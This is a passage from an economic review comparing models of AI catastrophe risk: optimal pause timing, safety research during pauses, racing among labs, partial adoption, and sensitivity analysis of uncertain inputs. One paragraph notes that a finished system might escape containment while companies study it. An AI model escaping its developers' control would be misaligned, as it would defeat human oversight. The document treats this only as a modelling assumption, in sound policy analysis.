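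Discounting lengthens the wait in this version because the extra centuries of life count for less, while the danger at launch is immediate. The effect is large only when safety improves slowly. At a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the optimal wait is zero without discounting, 3 years at a discount rate of 1.5%, and 56 years at 5%. Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high. For starting risks of 50% or more, his tables support this only where safety improves by at least 10% a year.

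If life after a successful launch is also better than life today, the wait gets shorter. But with a 3% discount rate and safety improving by 10% a year, even an infinitely good future wouldn't justify an immediate launch at a risk above about 34%, because waiting improves the odds of reaching that future. Bostrom's planner still accepts risks that are high by most people's standards. In his version with twice the quality of life and some aversion to risk, a planner who starts with a risk of 50% or more launches when the risk has fallen to about 21% if safety improves by 10% a year, or to about 4% if safety improves by 50% a year.

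Jones's planner has much less to lose by waiting. In his central case AI speeds up growth but doesn't change mortality, so a year's delay costs only a year of faster growth. This is about 0.2% of welfare, equivalent to a background hazard less than a tenth as large as Bostrom's. In the build-or-forgo model, the planner just refuses to build at the AI researchers' median risk of 5%. If the planner can also wait, the answer depends on k:

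| Fall in launch risk per year (k) | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Never launch | – |
| 3% | 25 years | 2.4% |
| 10% | 14 years | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.4 years | 0.3% |

With k at 10%, the planner delays the launch instead of refusing it forever. Waiting and then launching gives expected welfare of 331.3, compared with 325 for never launching and 324.6 for launching at once. With k at 1%, the planner never launches, because ordinary growth keeps making people richer, which shrinks the extra benefit of AI faster than the risk falls.

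Houlden added pauses to Jones's other model, in which society chooses how long to run an AI that carries a yearly risk of catastrophe. In his example, AI brings 30% growth at a risk of 1% a year, and a six-month pause lowers the risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raised welfare only when curvature was low and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9%. The largest welfare gain was 3.3%, and losses in other cases were around 0.4%. When he let the planner choose the length of the pause, pausing was worthwhile only if safety improved quickly and either curvature or the discount rate was low.

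In August 2025, Houlden announced an error in his code for choosing the length of a pause. The code had found local optima, which are better than similar lengths but not necessarily the best overall. The corrected code found worthwhile pauses that the original had missed, so his first results understated the value of pausing.

A program that tries only short waits can easily select the wrong launch date in models like these. In the running example with k at 1%, launching at once gives expected welfare of 324.6 and waiting a year gives slightly less, so the program would select an immediate launch, although never launching is better.

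### Pausing early or late

The discussion so far has assumed that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers have the actual system to study, followed by diminishing returns. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system exists, at 25% a year for the next year, at 5% a year for the five years after that, and at 2% a year from then on. The first 3.6 months cut the risk by about 30%, which is more than the 23% cut from five years of research that lowered it by 5% a year before the system existed.

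Bostrom therefore recommends moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing before its full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best pause in this scenario is 3.6 months at a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80% or more. These are the points at which he assumes safety progress slows down. If the burst of progress lasted two years, many of the recommended pauses would probably be longer.

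A planner can also do better than setting a fixed launch date by testing the system during the pause. When Bostrom's planner starts out unsure how dangerous the system is, the planner launches earlier after good test results and later after bad ones. In the same scenario, testing adds about 14 months to the average wait and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%.

Gan gives nearly the opposite advice on timing. In his 18-month takeoff, which carries a 75% risk at full speed, he lets a regulator pause development once, for 12 months, and move the computing power for capability research to safety research. Afterwards the company repeats the development it would have done, at the original pace. The best time to start depends on whether stronger models make safety research more productive and whether earlier lessons still apply to them:

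| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that still applies at the end | Best start | Fall in probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | Month 0 | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | Month 9.2 | 47.9 points |

Waiting for better models helps noticeably only in the bottom row, where starting at once would still have lowered the probability by 44.8 points. Losing half of the knowledge makes the reduction around 16 points smaller if research productivity stays the same. Whether knowledge carries over therefore matters far more here than the exact month work starts.

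Bostrom and Gan disagree about timing largely because they make different assumptions about whether a system is dangerous before its launch. In Bostrom's model, an unlaunched system does no harm, so researchers can study it safely indefinitely. In Gan's model, the most advanced system is dangerous as long as it exists, even if development has stopped (the state risk of the previous section). A pause just before the end of the takeoff would then carry a more than 40% chance of catastrophe in its first month. Bostrom's late pause looks much better if companies can reliably contain a finished system, since otherwise it could escape while they are studying it.

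Pausing too early also carries a political risk. Bostrom warns that people might decide the pause was pointless and be less willing to pause again when it would do more good. Nobody can reliably estimate the size of this risk, but it counts against Gan's advice to start at once.

### Gan's learn-first policy

The regulator in Gan's model promises to keep the combined catastrophe hazard from three companies below 4.9% a month and to delay no advance in capability by more than 12 months. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is.

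Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the limit, even counting only the danger of having the model around. The hazard would have to halve 5.8 times to fall below the limit. Gan calculates that if a company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, or 17.2 months in total. The company has at most 30 months, 18 from a full-speed takeoff and 12 from the delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, 30 months are too few, and no rule can keep both promises.

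Under Gan's learn-first policy, the company spends the first year only on safety research. It then does the development it would have done at full speed. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development takes an eighth of its chips instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

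Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and they get no services for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is this small only because services are worth far more in the later years, when the models are better and computing power has kept growing. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a plan with a smaller loss also leaves an 8% risk. Under that plan, the company learns for only 7.5 months, resumes serving customers while it develops, and gives up 4.1% of the five-year value.

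The model takes the benefit of safety research as an input, so the 8% is not evidence that pausing works. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% and the 12-month limit on delay from the AI Futures Project, and he sets the productivity of safety research to match the Project's fall from 75% to 40%. He chose other inputs himself, such as computing power that doubles every six months. He says the results are implications of the Project's judgements, not estimates.

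The results are only as reliable as those judgements. If safety research were half as productive, the pause that Gan used to set up the model would leave a 57% chance of catastrophe instead of 40%. If researchers learned nothing, the chance would be 76%, slightly higher than with no pause. The policy would also be less effective if half of what researchers learned stopped working on later models, and would then require safety research to be more productive than the Project's judgement implies.

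The recommended length of the pause is also largely an assumption. Of the options Gan compares, the best is always either no pause or the full 12 months, which is how long he thinks a rival would need to catch up. His model leaves out ordinary deaths and other disasters, which are the reasons to stop waiting in Bostrom's model.

### Computing power during a pause

A 12-month pause at the start of Gan's takeoff lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything from safety research, because chip factories keep running during the pause unless governments stop them too. Waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but faster development afterwards avoids 0.201.

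A pause avoids about the same hazard whenever it starts, but the hazard of waiting rises as the current model gets more dangerous. The two hazards are equal for a pause that starts in month 12.8, and a pause that starts later raises the risk.

A longer takeoff shrinks this benefit. In Gan's formula, with a takeoff of 36 months and the same 75%, the pause lowers the probability by 2.3 percentage points instead of 4.7. Most of the danger in this case comes after month 31, when the company has so much computing power that the extra computing power from an early pause makes less difference to its speed.

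Waiting could also do more harm than good if rushing is dangerous. Bostrom adds that a sudden catch-up would give the world no time to gain experience with weaker systems first. At worst, he warns, a pause could last until consumer hardware can run a dangerous model, by which point governments could no longer control who has one.

The risk therefore depends heavily on what companies do after the pause. If they have to keep to their old pace, they can use the new chips for safety research and for serving customers. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 15% if companies pause for safety at the start and then develop at the old pace. It is 20% if they start a pause of the same length six weeks later and then return to full research effort.

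Growing computing power also makes a pause between rival countries harder to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If both stopped and the follower secretly restarted right away, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If it restarted two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months, so the leader would have less time to notice and respond.

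Closer monitoring can make up for the lost time, but it eventually costs more than the agreement is worth. With the costs and payoffs that *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes, countries can sustain a voluntary pause for 18.9 months. Joint safety research that each side can verify extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. The AI Futures Project's Plan A has the United States and China pause for five years from 2035, nearly twice as long as the longest of these. These durations depend on payoffs that nobody has measured, but the direction of the results is believable and suggests that a long pause would need limits on new chips as well as on training.

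### What recent proposals assume about k

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower capability gains. Gan reports that he argued this could buy a year or two for safety work, and that current models let safety researchers achieve much more than they could a few years earlier. The second claim is about k, which determines how much the extra time would reduce risk. Two years would bring a 20% launch risk down to 2.7% if k were 100%, but only to 16% if k were 10%.

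If k is high because models have become good research assistants, a pause keeps the assistants at their current level. Safety research then continues at today's speed but stops getting faster, which is a reason to pause later. But the assistants also speed up capability research, so not pausing could leave less time to use them for safety.

The AI Futures Project's judgement is easier to quantify. If a 12-month pause lowers the risk from 75% to 40%, it cuts the cumulative hazard by 63%, which for small risks means a k of about 100% a year. This is around ten times the rate Bostrom calls moderate. However, the judgement is an opinion about a package of assessments and limits on risk, which Gan treated as a pause.

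Even within Gan's model, k depends on how chips are used during a pause, so two 12-month pauses could produce very different amounts of safety. The AI Futures Project lists one option in which developers stop improving frontier models and use all their computing power to serve customers. Safety knowledge would then grow at half its usual speed, since researchers could still learn from models in use but would have no computing power of their own. If the chips used for capability research went to safety research instead, safety knowledge would grow 2.2 times as fast as usual.

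If the Project's judgement also applied to the AI researchers' 5% risk estimate, a year's pause would cut the risk to about 1.9%. Jones's planner would then prefer building AI to refusing it, with expected welfare of 334.7 against 325, though waiting about three years would be better still. If the risk fell by only 10% a year, it would still be 4.5% after one year, and the planner would have to wait another 13 years.

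## Modelling choices that can matter more than the numbers

Bostrom and Gan disagree about when to pause largely because their models differ in a *structural assumption*. A structural assumption is a decision about what a model contains, such as the form the danger takes or the options open to the planner. A *parameter value* is a number the modeller puts into the formulas after making those decisions.

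Economists usually test a conclusion by trying a range of parameter values, but this doesn't test the model's structure, because a different structure has different parameters. In Jones's build-or-forgo model, extinction happens on the day society adopts AI or not at all. Its probability can be anything from 0 to 100%, but no value in that range represents an extinction that comes 50 years later. With the rest of his central case unchanged, the planner would accept up to a 12.9% chance of extinction after 50 years, compared with 4.9% for immediate extinction. At the AI researchers' median of 5%, the planner therefore refuses AI if extinction would be immediate but builds it if extinction would come 50 years later.

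### When the danger comes

Growiec and Prettner come close to a controlled experiment on this question. They keep the same utility function and the same growth rates, and change only the form of the risk. In one version, AI either kills everyone as soon as it takes over or never does. In another, it is certain to kill everyone, but only at a later date. In the other two, the hazard rate mounts as consumption grows, either without limit or towards a ceiling. The table shows the most danger their planner accepts in return for 30% growth:

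| Form of the danger | γ = 1, discount rate 5% | γ = 1, discount rate 1% | γ = 1.5, discount rate 5% | γ = 1.5, discount rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate extinction (probability) | 34% | 69% | 0.28% | 0.22% |
| Certain extinction (earliest date) | 30 years | 85 years | 118 years | 613 years |
| Mounting hazard with a ceiling (ceiling per year) | 2.0% | 1.1% | 0.015% | 0.002% |
| Mounting hazard without limit (starting rate per year) | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.009% | 0.0006% |

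(The bottom row converts their results into a starting hazard. For γ = 1.5 they report roughly zero, and the figures here come from solving their formula.)

A lower discount rate makes the planner more patient, which has different effects in different rows. A more patient planner always requires a later extinction date, because the years lost after that date count for more. With logarithmic utility, the planner also accepts twice as much immediate risk, because the benefits of growth keep increasing and the later ones get more weight.

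Growiec and Prettner describe this second effect as general, but their table mostly shows the opposite when γ is above 1. With γ at 1.5, the acceptable immediate risk is 0.28% at a discount rate of 5%, 0.22% at 1% and 0.08% at 0.2%. When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling and AI only brings people to it sooner. A patient planner cares less about that than about losing everything that would come afterwards.

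In their preferred case, with γ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts an immediate risk of up to 0.28%. If the catastrophe would come 50 years after the takeover, the planner accepts up to about 1.2%, because discounting reduces a loss that far away to less than a quarter of its value. If the hazard grows without limit, they conclude that society should never develop the technology.

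"Never" is slightly too strong. Faster growth with no danger is always better than slower growth, so the planner must accept a small enough danger. In their formula, the planner accepts a hazard that starts at about 0.004% a year and takes 36 years to double. That is still tiny, and slightly below the 0.005% a year that the superforecasters' forecast implies. They allow for this in the note to their table, where they say that the tolerated hazard was too small for their numerical method to detect.

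The limits are this low partly because these hazards never end, so neither of the mounting forms suits someone who expects the danger to pass. A planner with logarithmic utility is far less cautious about mounting hazards and, at a discount rate of 3%, accepts one under which humanity's expected survival time is 52 years.

Assuming that a given danger comes later favours building AI, while assuming that it continues indefinitely favours refusing. Forecasts can help a little in choosing between these assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel expected substantial risk both before and after 2050, which fits poorly with a single moment of danger. But nobody can observe in time whether the danger eventually fades, so the choice will probably remain a matter of judgement.

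### Using only some of the technology

In Jones's model, the planner must adopt AI fully or not at all, and refuses it if the risk exceeds 4.9%. Suppose instead that the planner can adopt any share of it, and that the extra growth and the risk are both proportional to that share. The planner would then refuse AI altogether only if the risk of full adoption exceeded 15%. If that risk were 5%, the planner would adopt about a third, and consumption would grow at 4.8% a year, at a risk of 1.8%.

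Partial use is attractive here because the first few percentage points of extra growth are worth the most, but it works only if using less AI reduces the danger. If the whole risk comes from the first use, or from training the system, the choice is all-or-nothing again and the cutoff returns to 4.9%. Researchers can check whether damage from harms such as fraud rises with use. But a single deployment might be enough for an AI capable of seizing control to do so, and researchers could not rule that out using data on fraud.

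In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman let society adopt the new technology sector by sector. They assume a 20% chance of disaster, twice a survey's median estimate of existential risk, because they also want to include lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average and causes damage worth one to five times a sector's output. Only sectors that use the technology are damaged, and half of those can't switch back.

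The planner adopts the technology in a sector once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from getting stuck with it. That loss shrinks with each year that passes without a disaster, because a disaster becomes less likely. The probability of one falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 such years and about 3% after 40. The sectors with the least to lose adopt first. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. Solving the model's formula for the first sector gives 18 years before anyone uses the technology.

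Irreversibility causes all of this delay. If every sector could switch back, the planner would adopt the technology everywhere as soon as it produced more than the old one, which happens almost immediately in the paper's example.

They also find that faster growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, whereas in Jones's model it always raises the acceptable risk. When the new technology grows at 3.8% instead of 2.6%, the first sector adopts it after about 9 years instead of 18, but the last one waits almost 60 years instead of 40. This happens because they assume damage grows as fast as the technology's capabilities. A faster-growing technology leaves society with larger losses it can't undo, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with the technology's enormous future benefits. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, they find that faster growth speeds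 up adoption.

### Learning from time or from use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger just by waiting, because a disaster comes to light at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They assume this for simplicity, and argue that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, a 2024 paper by the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans (not the Gan who models pauses), makes the opposite assumption. Its model has two periods, and AI may or may not be harmful. If it is harmful, the chance that a regulator finds out by the second period equals the share of AI that society adopts in the first. Using more AI therefore has an extra benefit, because society learns sooner whether to stop.

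Take a case where the harm, if it exists, is three times the benefit, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Where learning needs only time, suppose that one period of study has a 50% chance of revealing the harm. Gans's formulas then give these shares for the first period:

| How society learns, and whether it can reverse adoption | 30% chance that AI is harmful | 35% chance that AI is harmful |
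|---|---|---|
| From use, reversible | 100% | 100% |
| From use, irreversible | 59% | 46% |
| From time, reversible | 100% | 0% |
| From time, irreversible | 0% | 0% |

If nobody could learn anything, the regulator would adopt AI fully whenever the chance of harm was below one in three, and otherwise not at all. With a 30% chance of harm, only the bottom row recommends waiting, and that row combines Acemoglu and Lensman's two assumptions. If adoption is irreversible but learning requires use, the best first step is to adopt more than half. With reversible adoption and learning from use, the regulator goes ahead at any chance of harm up to 49%. (The formula for this limit in the January 2024 version has a sign error and gives a higher figure.)

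For everyday harms, researchers could settle much of this disagreement by listing the problems that AI has caused and counting those that developers had found before release. Gans expects tests to miss harms that depend on how people respond. His example is education, where AI might demotivate students at first and provide personal tutoring later. Acemoglu and Lensman list learning through early use as a subject for future work, so they don't regard their own assumption as settled.

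The case for learning from use is much weaker when the risk is extinction. In Gans's model, a regulator observes the harm in the first period and reacts in the second, but nobody could react after extinction. Use of weaker systems could still provide warnings, but only if they fail in the same ways as the stronger systems that follow. Gans writes mainly about job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity. His result is a good argument for releasing tools that society can withdraw, but it doesn't support using a release to test whether a system will kill everyone.

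### One planner or several competitors

Acemoglu and Lensman also consider private firms, which adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax that differs by sector can correct this, and a ban on AI in the most dangerous sectors until it has a better record can partly correct it. But each sector in their model has only one firm, so no firm is trying to beat a rival.

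*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety lowers the chance of catastrophe. When more firms share the same pool of resources, they devote more of it to speed, and the risk rises. Above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good.

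Suppose building an AI system first is worth 100 to a firm, a catastrophe would cost the firm 1,000, and the first system has a 15% chance of causing one. A firm with no rivals would not build the system, because it would expect to gain 85 and lose 150. But if a rival will build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects to lose 150 and gain nothing. If it joins the race with an even chance of winning, its expected loss falls to about 108. Both firms would do better if neither built anything. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), arguing that a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

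*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) argues that such a race stops only if developers themselves bear the losses from ruin, and calculates how much private liability that would take. Legal liability may be hard to use for this, since no court would be left to enforce it after an extinction.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calibrates a similar race using his 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Three labs each choose how much computing power to put into capability research. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. Each lab therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger that speed adds.

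Gan measures the difference by calculating how much an extra month of delay must lower the cumulative hazard before a lab accepts it. Under a common rule that sets the same pace for everyone, a reduction of 0.0025 offsets the later payoff. A racing lab requires 0.083, or 33 times as much. Discounting and counting only a third of the danger account for 0.0075 of this, and the prize accounts for the rest. The common rule lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 69 and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

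No lab can reach that result alone. If one lab slows to the common pace and the others respond as they like, the probability falls only to 57%. A voluntary agreement would be unstable because each lab would gain by speeding up again. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, since each lab still gains as much from speed as before.

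Gan chose the strength of the prize in this model so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into capability research, the share he had already assumed. His estimate of how much of the danger comes from the contest is also fragile. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but only 39% if it is removed second. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, these figures fall to 69% and 20%. The advantage of a common rule over one lab's restraint depends much less on these choices.

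The common rule also differs from a planner's optimum because it maximises the three labs' expected earnings. It leaves out customers and people who would die waiting for better medicine. A planner who counted those deaths might prefer a takeoff shorter than 69 months.

Economists also disagree about whether more competitors make the race more dangerous. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. But Polborn (2025), in an earlier model, found that once there are at least two players, adding more makes everyone less reckless. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can push firms to deploy too early, but can also make them wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. Breaking up a large AI company could therefore raise or lower the risk.

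When a model replaces the planner with competitors, development is usually faster than a planner would choose, and the advice shifts from choosing the right pace to finding a rule that binds everyone. Researchers could test part of this by checking whether labs bring releases forward when a rival takes the lead, and whether they cut safety testing to do so. Such data would show how strongly labs respond to one another, but not how much danger the extra speed adds.

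### Whether developers choose their own safety effort

Gan fixes safety research at 5% of each lab's computing power. If his labs could choose, they would move all the computing power that serves customers into safety, because he leaves income from customers out of their payoff. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that safety competes with speed, so firms under pressure spend less on it. Letting developers choose how much to invest in safety therefore makes AI safer in Gan's model but can make it more dangerous in Bueno de Mesquita's.

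Forcing labs to spend more on safety reduces risk less if they can still choose their speed. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it falls to 4%. Labs also speed up when safety research becomes more productive, which offsets part of the benefit. If it becomes 25% more productive, the probability falls to 66%, compared with 63% if the labs kept their old pace.

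Limits on computing power can also backfire. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when there are few competitors, giving each firm more resources can lower the risk, because the firm can put more into safety as well as speed. With many competitors, extra resources raise the risk.

Regulators could find out which description is closer to the truth by requiring labs to report whether the computing power for additional safety research comes from serving customers, from capability research or from new chips. If it mostly comes from serving customers, safety rules will slow development less than a model like Bueno de Mesquita's implies, and governments would need a separate limit on the speed of development.

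## What happens when uncertain inputs are carried through the model

Economists usually test a growth-risk model by changing one input and holding the others at their central values. These *one-at-a-time* tests are easy to interpret, because any change in the answer must come from that input, but they miss the combined effects of changing several inputs together. In Jones's build-or-forgo model, raising growth with AI from 10% to 30% lifts the cutoff from 4.9% to 6.3%, while lowering curvature from 2 to 1 instead lifts it to 36%. Adding the two increases would give a cutoff of about 38%, but making both changes at once gives 67%.

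One-at-a-time tests miss more as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, picture every combination of three inputs as a point in a cube. One-at-a-time tests stay inside a sphere that fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs the equivalent share is 0.25%, so nearly all the combinations in which several inputs are extreme go untested. About a third of the 280 highly cited papers they reviewed relied on such tests. They also noticed that researchers in economics and medicine tend to vary all the inputs together to show how uncertain an answer is, then vary them one at a time to explain why. Jones's paper on safety spending follows this pattern.

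### Jones's ten million runs

A *Monte Carlo simulation* draws a random value for every uncertain input, solves the model, and repeats this many times. Jones did it ten million times, drawing each input independently and giving every value in its range the same chance:

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without safety spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove (φ) | 0.5 | 0–1 |
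| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates (ξ) | 0.5 | 0–0.99 |
| Value of life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

He kept curvature at 2 and the discount rate at about 1% a year, and gave future generations no weight. Two further sets of runs changed one of these choices each. One counted a future generation as large as the present one, and the other let the risk go up to 10%:

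| Result | Main runs | One future generation counts | Risk of up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the optimal spending shares | 8.1% of GDP | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Runs with no spending | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Runs with spending of at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

In more than 98% of the main runs, the planner spends either nothing or at least 1% of GDP. With ten million draws, random error in the 33.1% is about 0.03 percentage points. That error applies to the average over Jones's chosen ranges, and the ranges are much less certain. The main runs exclude any risk above 2%, although the median AI researcher's estimate is 5%. Extending the range to 10% raises the average risk to 5% and multiplies mean spending by two and a half.

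Taking more random draws would not reveal a mistake that every run shares. For example, if Jones's planner pays for every year of spending instead of only one, the share of runs with no spending rises from 33% to roughly 85%.

Jones doesn't defend the flat distributions in any detail. Even when nobody knows the true risk, a flat distribution is an assumption that affects the results. Suppose instead that the risk lies between 0.01% and 2% and each doubling is equally likely, so a risk between 0.1% and 0.2% is as likely as one between 1% and 2%. The average risk then falls from 1% to 0.38%. With the other inputs at their baselines, Jones's planner spends nothing when the risk is below 0.24%, which happens in 12% of draws under the flat distribution and about 60% under the alternative. Forecasters' estimates of the risk differ by factors of hundreds, so the alternative is at least as easy to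 defend as the flat distribution.

Independence is also more a default assumption than a finding. In *Uncertainty quantification and global sensitivity analysis for economic models*, Harenberg, Marelli and colleagues (2019) say that modellers may treat inputs as independent when they have no further information. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) treats them as independent because they come from unrelated data sources, which is a better reason. It holds when the data are good, because the remaining uncertainty is then mostly measurement error, and errors from separate sources are unlikely to be related. Jones has no data on φ or ξ, so his uncertainty is about what the world is like, and safety research may well be hard in a world where AI is very dangerous.

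If φ falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the risk rises from zero to 2%, the average removable risk is 0.33%, compared with 0.5% if the two are independent. If φ instead rises from 0 to 1, the average is 0.67%. With the other inputs at their baselines, Jones's method gives optimal spending of about 11% of GDP when φ falls with the risk and 19% when it rises.

### Which inputs are worth learning about

Variance-based measures attribute the spread in a simulation's results to its inputs. The *first-order Sobol index* of an input is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned that input exactly and nothing else. The *total index* adds the share due to the input's interactions with other inputs.

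The removable risk in Jones's model is a simple case because it equals φ × δ₀. Over his ranges, learning either φ or δ₀ alone would eliminate 43% of the variance in removable risk. The remaining 14% comes from their interaction, since a high φ matters only if there is a risk to remove. Each input therefore has a total index of 57%. Jones doesn't report such a breakdown for optimal spending.

Harenberg and colleagues used a standard model of business cycles to test whether the size or the persistence of productivity shocks explains more of the swings in output. Tests that varied one input at a time ranked the two differently depending on the starting values, because each input amplifies the other's effect. The Sobol indices gave a single ranking over the inputs' whole range.

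Tadepalli applies the same method to whether AI will cause a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating without more chips or researchers. The answer affects the benefits side of growth-risk models. An explosion occurs in 49% of 200,000 draws. Learning how fast AI is getting cheaper to run at a given level of performance would remove 45% of the variance in the outcome, and learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between the first input and the rest. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is a share of draws and not the probability of an explosion, so an economist shouldn't use it in a model as the chance of very fast growth.

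Even when an input causes most of the variance in a model's output, learning its true value may not help a planner. The *value of information* is the gain in expected welfare from learning something before making a decision. Suppose the risk in Jones's build-or-forgo model is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The average is 5%, so the planner refuses to build and gets a welfare of 325. A planner who could learn the risk first would build if it were 1% and refuse if it were 9%, which raises expected welfare to 331.6, a gain of about 2%. If the risk is instead equally likely to be 6% or 20%, learning it is worth nothing, because the planner refuses either way.

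Forecasters sometimes use the same name for a different quantity. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and forecasters to find events that would change their minds about AI causing human extinction by 2100. They had eight superforecasters rate the resulting questions by how far the answers should shift their beliefs. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as popular questions on forecasting sites. This measure can help show why people disagree, but a large shift in belief matters to a planner only if it crosses a cutoff.

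### Why the average of the best budgets is not the best budget

Suppose φ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and everything else in Jones's spending model stays at its baseline. If φ is 0, no safety measure works and the best budget is zero. If φ is 1, spending can remove the whole risk and the best budget is about 23% of GDP. A simulation would average these to 11.6%, but a planner who has to set the budget before learning φ should spend 15.8%.

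The planner chooses 15.8% because expected risk depends only on the average φ. A dollar has an even chance of being wasted and an even chance of removing twice as much risk as in the baseline, so its expected effect is the same as with a φ of 0.5. The average of the best budgets for the two extreme values of φ is lower than the best budget for the middle value, because the best budget rises steeply at first as φ increases and then levels off.

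Climate economists have dealt with this problem for years. In *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, Lemoine and Rudik (2017) point out that the policymaker in each Monte Carlo run knows every input, and only the modeller is uncertain. The average of the runs therefore describes a policymaker who will learn every input just before acting. Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, call this method an averaged sensitivity analysis. According to Lemoine and Rudik, Crost and Traeger also showed that it can imply that uncertainty calls for less action when it calls for more, or the reverse.

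Jones's 8.1% is an average of this kind. With the same distributions and formula, a planner who had to choose one budget before learning any of the five inputs would spend about 10.6% of GDP a year. If the planner has to pay for every year of spending, the average is too high instead of too low. The right budget is then zero, but about 15% of the runs still justify some spending, which keeps the average above zero. Gilson's article for Stanford's business school nevertheless reports slightly more than 8% of GDP as "optimal spending" across the simulations. Jones told Gilson that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

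Real governments can also revise a budget as they learn. Lemoine and Rudik recommend computing a rule that sets each year's policy according to what the policymaker knows by then, though such a rule is much harder to compute. In the example with φ, if the government could find out before committing the money whether safety spending works, the expected net gain would rise by about half under Jones's method. This favours paying early for research that shows whether safety measures work, even if the first results protect nobody.

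A planner who doesn't trust any probability distribution can choose a policy without one. In his paper on safety research and compute, Gan considers 13 versions of how safety research might work, some of which combine several unfavorable assumptions. He looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case *regret*, the shortfall from the best rule the regulator could have chosen with full knowledge. In the example with φ, this gives a budget of 11.6%, which matches the simulation's average only by coincidence. Preparing for the worst case, as Lashkari suggests considering, gives a budget of zero. Both methods avoid made-up probabilities, but whoever chooses the extreme cases has a lot of influence over the result.

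### Averaging risks

If the benefits of AI are known, only the mean risk matters in choosing whether to build it. An even chance that the risk is 0% or 10% leads to the same choice as a risk known to be 5%.

A survey's mean and median can therefore fall on opposite sides of a cutoff. If AI brought 10% growth and also cut mortality by a tenth, the cutoff would be 9.7%, so the planner would build AI if they used the AI researchers' median estimate of 5%, but not if they used the mean of 16.2%. A planner who thinks the highest answers are careless should give them less weight and say so, instead of switching to the median.

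Yearly hazards are different, because the chance of survival is not linear in the hazard rate. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 0% or 2% a year forever. The average is 1%, but humanity has a 51% chance of surviving 200 years, compared with 14% under a constant 1% hazard. Each safe year is evidence that the hazard is zero, so after a safe century the probability of zero hazard has risen from 50% to 88%, and the expected hazard has fallen to 0.24% a year.

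In Jones's model of how long to run AI, a planner with logarithmic utility stops after 40 years if the hazard is known to be 1%, but never stops if it is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, because the gains have no limit if the hazard is 0%. When the curvature of utility is 2, the gains do have a limit, and the same uncertainty lengthens the run only from 4.5 years to about 5. An economist who uses a survey in such a model should convert each respondent's forecast into a survival curve and average the curves, because averaging the hazards first makes survival look less likely than the respondents think it is.

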